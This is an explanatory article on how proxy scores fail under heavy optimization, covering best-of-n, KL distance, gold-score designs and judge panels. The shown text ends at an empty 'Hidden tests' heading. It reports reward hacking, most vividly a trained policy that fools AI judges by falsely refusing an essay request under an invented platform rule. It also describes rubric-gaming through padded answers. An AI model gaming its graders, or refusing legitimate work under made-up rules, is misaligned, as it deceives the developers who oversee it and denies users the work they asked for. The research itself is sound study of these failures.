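# Measuring how a proxy score fails as optimization increases

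## Proxy scores, true quality and the budget of optimization

Developers of AI systems can rarely measure directly what they want from a system. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, and paying a person to judge every output is too slow and too expensive for training. Developers therefore optimize a substitute that a computer can calculate, such as the score of a second model that imitates human judgement, the verdict of an AI judge, or the number of tests that a piece of code passes. The substitute agrees with true quality often enough that optimizing one improves the other, at least at first. With more optimization, the score can keep rising without a matching improvement in quality. The adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" describes this problem. It is known as Goodhart's law and goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart.

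A developer cannot use the adage to work out how much optimization a given measure can take before quality falls, or how much quality is lost beyond that point. Researchers have tried to measure both by experiment. In a series of measurements called a sweep, they optimize an imperfect score by a known amount, measure the change in quality, optimize further, and plot the results.

### The parts of a sweep

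The *policy* is the model that produces the outputs and that the optimization acts on. In most work on this subject, it is a language model that writes a response to a prompt. The *proxy score* is the number that the optimization increases.

Proxy scores come from instruments such as reward models, AI judges and verifiers. A *reward model* is usually a language model with an extra output layer that yields a single number. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people mark the better response in each pair, and train the model to give that response the higher number. A *verifier* is a program, such as a test suite or a checker of mathematical answers, that accepts or rejects an output. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as variants of one thing, because each compresses a rich aim into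 a simple signal, so outputs of very different quality can receive the same score. For example, a checker that examines only the final answer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. An incorrect output that a verifier accepts is a *false accept*, and a policy in training can learn to produce false accepts instead of solutions.

The *gold score* stands in for true quality and is trusted more than the proxy. Researchers calculate it at every point of the sweep but never optimize it. It may be a count of human votes, the output of a much larger reward model, or a check against the known right answer to a problem. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures.

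Two methods of optimization are most common. In *best-of-n*, the policy generates n responses to the same prompt, the proxy scores them, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, and n = 1 means no optimization. *Reinforcement learning* changes the policy. The policy generates responses, the proxy scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle repeats with the updated policy for hundreds or thousands of steps.

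The *optimization budget* is the amount of optimization that a researcher applies. It can be counted in samples or training steps, or measured by the *KL distance* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one. For each response the optimized policy writes, one divides its probability under that policy by its probability under the initial policy, and the KL distance is the average logarithm of these ratios. If every response has become about 2.7 times likelier, the distance is one nat, the unit used with natural logarithms. Restricting a policy to a chosen 1 percent of its own responses, without changing their relative odds, moves it 4.6 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the average true score to measure how well one has optimized and the KL distance to measure how much.

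### A gap, a plateau and a fall

Writers use "overoptimization" and "reward hacking" for three different observations: the proxy score exceeds the gold score, the gold score has stopped rising, or the gold score is falling. Here, *overoptimization* means only that the gold score falls while the proxy score still rises.

A gap between proxy score and true quality tends to appear as soon as selection begins. Among responses of equal quality, the one the proxy overrates most gets the highest score, so picking the top score selects for error as well as quality. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that control robots, where selection increasingly favours candidates with overly optimistic predicted scores as n, the number of candidates, grows.

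The gap can be harmless, though. Wahi gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. The constant doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n picks the same response as it would with the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which most later sweeps build on, considers a less trivial case in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Any gain in the proxy score is then part real improvement and part luck, in proportion to the variances of the gold score and the noise. If the variances are equal, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, one point above average on the gold score. Under this model, the gap keeps widening as optimization increases, but the gold score also keeps rising.

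The size of a gap also depends on the units and zero point of the two scores, so Wahi wants both scores reported separately. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses separate terms from economics, calling proxy reward minus gold reward "rent" and the fall in gold reward "deadweight loss".

On a plateau, the proxy score keeps rising while quality stays the same. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt made a model adopt the vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The pass rate on one of the judge's criteria rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Anyone watching only the pass rate would have reported a large improvement.

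Published descriptions of overoptimization don't always distinguish a plateau in true quality from a fall. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both in the caption of its one figure on overoptimization, where true preference "eventually saturates or decreases". *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also refers to performance that plateaus or degrades, but its definition covers only a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. The difference matters when deciding when to stop. Optimizing for too long on a plateau wastes computing time, whereas on a falling curve it produces a model that is worse than an earlier one despite having the highest proxy score so far.

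If the gold score falls, the budget at which it was highest is the *peak budget*. A fall to the starting value or below is a *collapse*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows a clear case of a fall with best-of-n on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. As n grows, the average accuracy of the kept answers first rises and then declines. Accuracy is measured against known answers, so the decline doesn't depend on subjective judgments of quality.

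### What a single prompt looks like

The smooth rise and fall can't be observed on any given question. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n kept for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, the proxy reward model had 12 million, and the reward model that supplied the gold score had 6 billion.

| n | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
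|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100, 300 and 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as n increases, because a new answer replaces the old one only if its proxy score is higher. The gold score rises up to the sponge answer, falls by the tornado answer, and then rises again. Someone who stopped at n = 10 would conclude that optimization works, but by n = 1,000 they would see a textbook case of overoptimization. The gold score is highest at n = 30,000, which is odd because the riddle's correct answer is a sponge, and the pothole answer got a higher gold score than the sponge answer.

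On a single prompt, the gold score can change only when a new answer gets the highest proxy score so far, and the size and direction of each jump depend on which answer was sampled. Averaging over many prompts largely cancels this randomness and shows the underlying trend. Gao and colleagues note in the caption to the example that single questions don't follow as clean a trend as the average does. Because the smooth curve exists only as an average, the budget at which it peaks depends on the policy, the proxy and the whole set of prompts, and doesn't identify the best n for any one question.

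### The human-judged sweep of 2020

The first experiments used human judges. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on human labels and then trained a language model against it. To keep the policy close to its starting point, they subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL distance from that point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, varied the strength of the same kind of penalty to control how far the policy was optimized.

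The task was to summarize Reddit posts. In the main result, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size. In a side experiment, the team used an earlier version of the reward model to test how far they could optimize against it. They trained policies with stronger and weaker penalties, where a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point, and asked hired labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the references. Under light optimization the summaries improved. Under heavier optimization the labelers' preference fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference, so that higher scores went with summaries people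 liked less.

The policy at the far end of that sweep had a KL distance of about 250 nats, compared with 18 and 14 for the policies the team finally used. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, it wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued in the same style before pleading for help. The same misspellings and plea, usually some version of "pls halp", appear in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate and a secretive girlfriend. Training had produced a formula that scored well on almost any post. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

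They ran a second comparison using best-of-n, with n up to 2,048. The proxies were three of their reward models and ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Human preference peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Evidently, a fixed formula for counting words can fail in the same way as a learned score.

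The 2020 sweep covered only one task, and every point on the curve needed new human votes. According to Gao and colleagues, the expense of collecting such votes is why people had often observed the effect but not carefully measured it. They replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which made long, dense sweeps affordable and allowed them to fit formulas to the results. Aouad and colleagues used this design again in 2026, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

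### Shape and foresight

Work since then has addressed two questions, the first of which is the shape of the curve. An imperfect proxy does not necessarily produce the familiar rise followed by a fall. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy too hard must degrade performance. According to Wahi, their analysis also allows a steady improvement, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. A fitted curve has to be tested against those alternatives and against the plateau.

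The other question is whether the early part of the curve can be used to predict the rest. The proxy score keeps rising both before and after the gold score peaks, so it can't be used to locate the peak, and the gold score is usually harder to obtain. A developer who has measured quality at a few small budgets would like to predict from those measurements where the peak lies before optimizing that far.

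## Counting the budget in samples, KL distance and training steps

Predicting what happens under heavier optimization requires a unit for the amount of optimization. Samples and training steps are easy to count, but samples apply only to best-of-n and steps only to reinforcement learning. KL distance applies to both methods. It works well for comparing runs of the same method but badly for comparing different methods.

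### From samples to nats

In symbols, with π₀ for the initial policy, π for the optimized one and π(y | x) for the probability that π writes response y to prompt x, the KL distance for a prompt is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses y written by π

and researchers then average it over prompts. Because π writes the responses in the average, a response that π has stopped writing contributes nothing. One that π writes often and π₀ almost never wrote contributes a great deal.

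For best-of-n, the KL distance can be calculated from n alone. The derivation replaces each response with its rank u, the share of the initial policy's responses that the proxy scores lower. A random response from the initial policy is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, and best-of-n keeps the highest of n such ranks. All n ranks fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the highest has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a response at rank u. With n = 2, for example, the median response is as likely as before and the best response is twice as likely.

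The KL distance is the average logarithm of that factor, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the kept responses. Their average log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL distance for best-of-n is nearly one nat less than log n when n is large. It would be log n if best-of-n picked a random response from the top 1/n, but the response it keeps often ranks lower than that.

| n | KL distance (nats) | d, its square root |
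|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

At large n, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so best-of-n can apply only a small amount of optimization. The final summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues were at 14 and 18 nats. By this formula, matching those distances with best-of-n would take about 3 million and 180 million samples per prompt. Matching their heavily overoptimized policy, at 250 nats, would take about 10¹⁰⁹ samples.

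Gao and colleagues write their curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance. When a policy changes slightly, its KL distance is roughly proportional to the square of the size of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance.

### When the formula overstates the distance

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs and a proxy that prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the preferred output with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is already 99.9% at n = 10. The KL distance can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the policy always returns the preferred output, but the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

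The derivation goes wrong in the step from ranks back to responses. In the example, every rank above one half belongs to the same output, so the distinctions between those ranks are lost. Losing distinctions can reduce a KL distance but never increase it, which is the data processing inequality. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses this inequality to state when the formula is exact: every response has its own score, there are infinitely many possible responses, and the scores have a continuous distribution without gaps. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, also describe the formula as a bound that is tight under some assumptions. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many responses, so the formula can be very close but not exact.

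The formula's accuracy depends on how often the policy gives the same response. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. To guarantee an error below 0.1 nats at n = 1,000, δ must be no more than about 1 in 20 million. Long responses easily meet this condition. For example, a response of 100 tokens (words or word fragments), each with a probability of 0.8, has an overall probability of about 1 in 5 billion. But short factual answers are often too probable to meet it. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n = 20. The reward in these tests was the response's probability under the initial policy, so the highest-scoring answer was also the most common.

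Verifiers create the same problem because every output they accept gets the same top score. Resampling until the verifier accepts an output restricts the policy to the accepted share w of its own outputs. Beirami and colleagues show that the resulting KL distance from the original policy is log(1/w) nats. If w is 10%, even unlimited resampling moves the policy only 2.3 nats. When the proxy is a pass-or-fail test, the number of attempts is a more useful axis than KL distance.

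Overstating the KL distance moves points on a best-of-n curve to the right without changing their height. Published curves that rely on the formula may therefore understate how much best-of-n gains per nat, and a peak may lie at a smaller KL distance than plotted. Beirami and colleagues propose an alternative estimate that uses the probability of the kept response under the initial policy. This estimate stayed close to the true distance in their numerical examples, although it can vary a lot when a rare response has the highest score. They conjecture that its average never falls below the true distance. This held in tens of thousands of random trials, but they have not proved it.

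### One pool of samples for every n

Running best-of-n many times and averaging the results is an obvious but wasteful way to measure the gold score at a given n. A single trial at every n from 1 to 1,000 would take 500,500 samples per prompt and still give a very noisy curve.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, their work on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, describe a better method. One draws a single pool of N responses and calculates what best-of-n would have kept from every possible subset of size n. Nobody has to list the subsets. After sorting the pool by proxy score from lowest to highest, the response in position i wins exactly those subsets in which the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its weight is therefore

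C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for best-of-n is the weighted sum of the gold scores.

With four responses and n = 2, there are six pairs. From the lowest proxy score to the highest, the responses have the higher score in 0, 1, 2 and 3 of these pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose their gold scores, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The response with the highest proxy score then has the third-highest gold score.

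| n | Weights, in ascending order of proxy score | Estimated gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

Four responses are enough to produce a rise and a fall. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average over many pools, and it needs only one proxy score and one gold score per response. Gao and colleagues used it for both scores at every intermediate n. Aouad and colleagues used it on 128 test prompts with 8,192 responses each.

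The estimates are less reliable at the right-hand end of the curve. When n equals N, the estimate uses only one response per prompt, so with 128 prompts the last point is an average of only 128 gold scores. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, which alone can make a curve look smooth. If a response near the top of the ranking happens to have a high gold score, it raises several neighbouring points together.

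### KL distance during training

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the best-of-n formula, but KL distance can be estimated from its definition. One samples a batch of responses from the current policy, subtracts each response's log-probability under the initial policy from its log-probability under the current policy, and averages the differences. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small changes per token add up. If the current policy makes each token it writes 10% more likely than the initial policy did, the total for a 100-token response is 9.5 nats, nearly as much as the formula gives for best-of-60,000.

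Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They note that best-of-n always searches close to the initial policy, whereas each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced. If every step moves the policy by the same amount in roughly the same direction, d grows in proportion to the number of steps and the KL distance grows with its square. A run that has moved 1 nat after 100 steps would reach 4 nats after 200 and 25 after 500. Steps in random directions would partly cancel, and the KL distance would grow only in proportion to their number, so the quadratic growth suggests that training pushes the policy in a fairly consistent direction.

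Gao and colleagues rely on this pattern when they consider training in rounds, with a new reward model for each round. They assume that the values of d for the rounds add up, which they call a simplifying assumption.

A KL penalty changes how KL distance grows with training steps. In their runs with stronger penalties, the distance levelled off, so later steps hardly moved the policy any further. Even without an explicit penalty, their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), slows the growth in distance by discouraging each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. Their 6-billion-parameter policy also moved a shorter KL distance than their 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps. A step count is therefore hard to interpret outside its own training setup, since the learning rate, batch size and number of responses per prompt also affect how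 each step changes the policy.

### Exponential tilting

It is possible to calculate what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would achieve if it worked perfectly. The aim is to maximize the average proxy score minus 1/β times the KL distance, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The policy that does this best is

π_β(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · proxy score of y)

where the sign ∝ means that one rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is *exponential tilting*. If one response scores a point higher than another, tilting multiplies the odds between them by e^β, or about 7.4 when β = 2. Setting β to zero gives back the initial policy, and a very large β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response. No other policy at the same KL distance has a higher average proxy score.

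Researchers can approximate tilting without training anything. Aouad and colleagues took their pool of 8,192 responses per prompt, weighted each response in proportion to exp(β · proxy score), and calculated the weighted gold score and the KL distance within the pool. The distance can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, which it reaches when a single response has all the weight.

Best-of-n is closely related to tilting. Mroueh proves that, for bounded rewards, the difference between a best-of-n policy and a tilted policy with a comparable KL budget shrinks as the budget grows. Beirami and colleagues give an example with only three possible outputs. Best-of-n and tilting assign different probabilities to these outputs, but at a given KL distance their responses beat those of the initial policy almost equally often. Aminian and colleagues study a method between the two, soft best-of-n, which draws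 n candidates and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(β · proxy score). When β is very large, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. In their analysis and experiments, soft best-of-n reduces the harm from overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

Tilting is still a limited substitute for training. Aouad and colleagues find that their results also hold under tilting, but both of their optimization methods choose among the same responses from the initial policy. A policy in training can learn to write responses that would never appear in a pool of 8,192, including ones the proxy badly overrates. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

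### Why the units do not convert

KL distance can't be used to convert between methods, for instance by treating a policy trained to 10 nats as equivalent to best-of-60,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also took more to overoptimize. Some difference is expected because tilting obtains the highest proxy score possible for a given KL distance and best-of-n comes close to it, so training can do only slightly better than best-of-n but can do much worse.

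One way to do worse is to change things that have no effect on the score. Suppose the initial policy opens half its responses with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the choice affects neither the proxy score nor the gold score. If training happens to settle on one word, the policy's KL distance from the initial policy grows by 0.69 nats. Twenty independent habits of this kind add up to 13.9 nats, more than the KL distance of best-of-60,000 sampling.

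Conversely, a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL distance, as Gao and colleagues point out. Suppose a policy learns to always give a harmful response to one prompt in a thousand, and the initial policy would have given that response once in a million attempts. The KL distance is 13.8 nats on that prompt but only 0.014 averaged over all prompts, so the change would barely count towards a limit on average KL distance.

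OpenAI makes the same point, remarking that "not all nats are equal". In the settings its researchers had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. They found best-of-n more efficient per nat for small budgets, but it needs more computation than reinforcement learning for large ones. Drawing more samples can also bring benefits that KL distance doesn't measure. In WebGPT, best-of-64 outperformed the model trained with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI suggests this may be partly because drawing 64 answers involved visiting many more websites.

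The KL distance in nats at which the true score peaks is useful only if the optimization method is reported with it. Within each method, Gao and colleagues found clean trends and consistent peaks as KL distance increased, so they could fit a separate curve to each method.

### The proxy score as the axis

The proxy score itself can also serve as the horizontal axis, and it is available throughout training. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in the proxy score early on to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. These differences would be easy to miss on a KL axis, where the reinforcement learning curve stretches far to the right.

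The proxy score has drawbacks as a unit. Reward models have no natural zero or scale, so Gao and colleagues had to shift and rescale theirs before comparing them. A verifier's pass rate can't exceed 100%, and once it is close to that, further training barely raises it even if the policy is still changing. The proxy score is also hard to forecast. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for it as a function of KL distance, so a peak at a given proxy score is hard to convert into a number of samples or steps.

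The choice of axis can change whether a training technique looks harmful. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with and without a KL penalty had the same gold score at the same KL distance, so on that axis the penalty did no harm and acted like stopping early. But the penalized runs had a higher proxy score at that distance. The penalty therefore looks harmful when gold score is plotted against proxy score, because the policy needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

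## What stands in for true quality

The vertical axis of a sweep needs as much care as the horizontal one because the gold score is itself a measurement, and errors in it can change a curve's height and even its direction. Researchers have used human votes, second reward models, panels of AI judges and hidden tests as stand-ins for true quality, and each misses something different.

### Human votes

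New votes on the optimized outputs, as in the 2020 sweep, come closest to measuring what a developer wants to know. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this the rigorous method but note that it can be slow and expensive.

Human evaluation is expensive because small differences take many comparisons to detect. If people prefer the optimized policy's responses 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500 comparisons to place that result two standard errors from an even split. A curve with 20 such points would take 50,000.

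Voters also disagree with one another. On about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Collecting more votes averages out random disagreement, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most voters share. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

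### A second reward model from the same votes

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to reuse old votes. They split their preference data into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies against the first model and scored the outputs with the second, much as one tests a student on questions that weren't in the exercises. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the higher average, and the gap grew. (A gap of this kind does not show that quality fell.)

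The split exposes errors that depend on which comparisons ended up in which half. Suppose that, by chance, the winning answers in the first half often open with a compliment. The first model may learn to reward compliments, but the second probably won't. But if the crowdworkers favour long answers regardless of content, both models learn that preference, and both scores rise as answers get longer. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in correlated ways. The second model is also no more accurate than the first when both have the same size and the same amount of data.

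### The synthetic gold design

Gao and colleagues avoided the question of accuracy by letting a reward model define true quality. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a large reward model as the gold model and keep it fixed. Theirs had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human labels for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows instructions.
2. Have the policy write pairs of responses to the same prompts, and label the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They made 100,000 such comparisons and held back 10% for validation.
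3. Train smaller reward models, here from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining comparisons. These are the proxies.
4. Optimize the policy against one proxy, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
5. Score the outputs at each budget with both models, after shifting the scores so that the initial policy averages zero on each.

The proxies are trained only on which response won, not on the gold scores, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one and the proxies have to infer how much better the winner was. This makes a proxy imperfect in roughly the same way as a reward model trained on human votes.

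The labels are cleaner than human ones, though, because the gold model is always consistent, while two people shown the same pair often disagree. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier and they dropped the idea.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment can't detect any difference between the gold model and what people want. Suppose the gold score equals true quality plus an error, and the proxy score equals the gold score plus a second error. Suppose also that true quality and the two errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1.5 points above average on the gold score but only 1 point above average in true quality. The real shortfall is 1 point, but the experiment shows only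 0.5. The gold model's preference for "a pothole" in the riddle from the first section was an example of the first kind of error.

Errors that the two models share are even harder to detect. If the gold model overrates confident answers, the proxy learns to do the same from its labels, and optimization raises both scores together. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world. The problem remains in newer work such as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), where the gold judge, the proxies and the second judge used in an inconclusive audit all belong to the Qwen3 family.

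### When the gold judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this blind spot in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned in writing before scoring, and then trained policies against each judge.

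Optimizing against judges that didn't reason produced the familiar pattern, in which the proxy score climbed towards 9 and the gold score eventually fell. Both scores kept rising with the reasoning judges, so the curves alone would suggest that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The researchers then inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy consistently. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B replied that the platform did not allow it to write essays. It marked the end of its response, added a note approving of the refusal, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. The gold judge's instructions already included a defence against such tricks, and stricter versions didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a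 public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

The reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the gold score fell again during policy training, although the smaller judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well as it had with the step (85.1 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). One explanation is that the judges trained by imitation had copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so the outputs they scored too highly also got high scores from the gold judge.

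### Panels of judges

A panel of models from different companies is less exposed to the quirks of any one of them, but it provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known labels. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item in the whole set.

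### Reward hacking against rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, contains the most detailed use of a panel in a sweep. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", written for one prompt. A language model called the training verifier decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

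The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each domain. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, scored the same responses with the same rubrics. Any gap between the verifier's reward and the panel's therefore comes from their verdicts on individual criteria.

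Every 25 training iterations, the researchers measured an *exploitation rate* on 300 test prompts per domain. The rate is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier credits it now but did not 25 iterations earlier. If the panel unanimously rejects four of ten equally weighted, newly credited criteria, the rate is 40%.

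| Training verifier | Domain | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise because false credits multiply or because genuine improvements run out. The panel's own reward helps to distinguish these cases. In the medical run with the weak verifier, that reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by iteration 250 and then fell to 0.36 by iteration 450, while the training verifier's reward kept climbing until near the end. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians and a different AI grader, the weakly supervised policy similarly peaked at iteration 200 and then lost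 a quarter of its gain, while the strongly supervised policy kept nearly all of its gain. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points in the exploitation rate under the weak verifier.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a compound requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or covered a related topic instead of the exact point. A stronger verifier therefore reduced the gaming but did not end it.

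How far it fell short is less certain, because the panel may not be the better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models' verdicts with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels per domain from medical and science experts. On a 100-point measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the weak verifier 76.3 and 74.5, and the strong verifier 80.2 and 80.1. The experts' labels therefore support the panel over the weak verifier but not over the strong one, and some credits the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may have been correct. The study also had only one training run per setting.

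Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy rubrics without seeing them. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But its validation relies on the panel and the rubrics, so it misses whatever they miss.

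*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar design, with one gold judge from another model family. It measures the share of all criteria, not only new ones, that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a divergence between the two curves during training. That holds when the bias is constant, but the policy in Liu and colleagues' study learned to trigger a bias that had not mattered before.

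### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three panel models to compare the final policy from the strong-verifier medical run with the untrained one. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. A sweep with the same outputs and judges could therefore show either improvement or decline, depending only on the judges' instructions.

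The ratings without a rubric explain much of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8 and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. Longer answers meet more of the criteria that reward presence, and responses nearly tripled in length. The researchers present the link between the rubrics' imbalance and the drop in quality as a correlation, since they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics to test it. A better verifier still helped, as the overall rating on science prompts fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and by 0.31 with the strong one.

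The verdict without a rubric may not be the true one. For that comparison, the judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that the training had produced. No human experts compared the two policies' responses.

### Hidden tests

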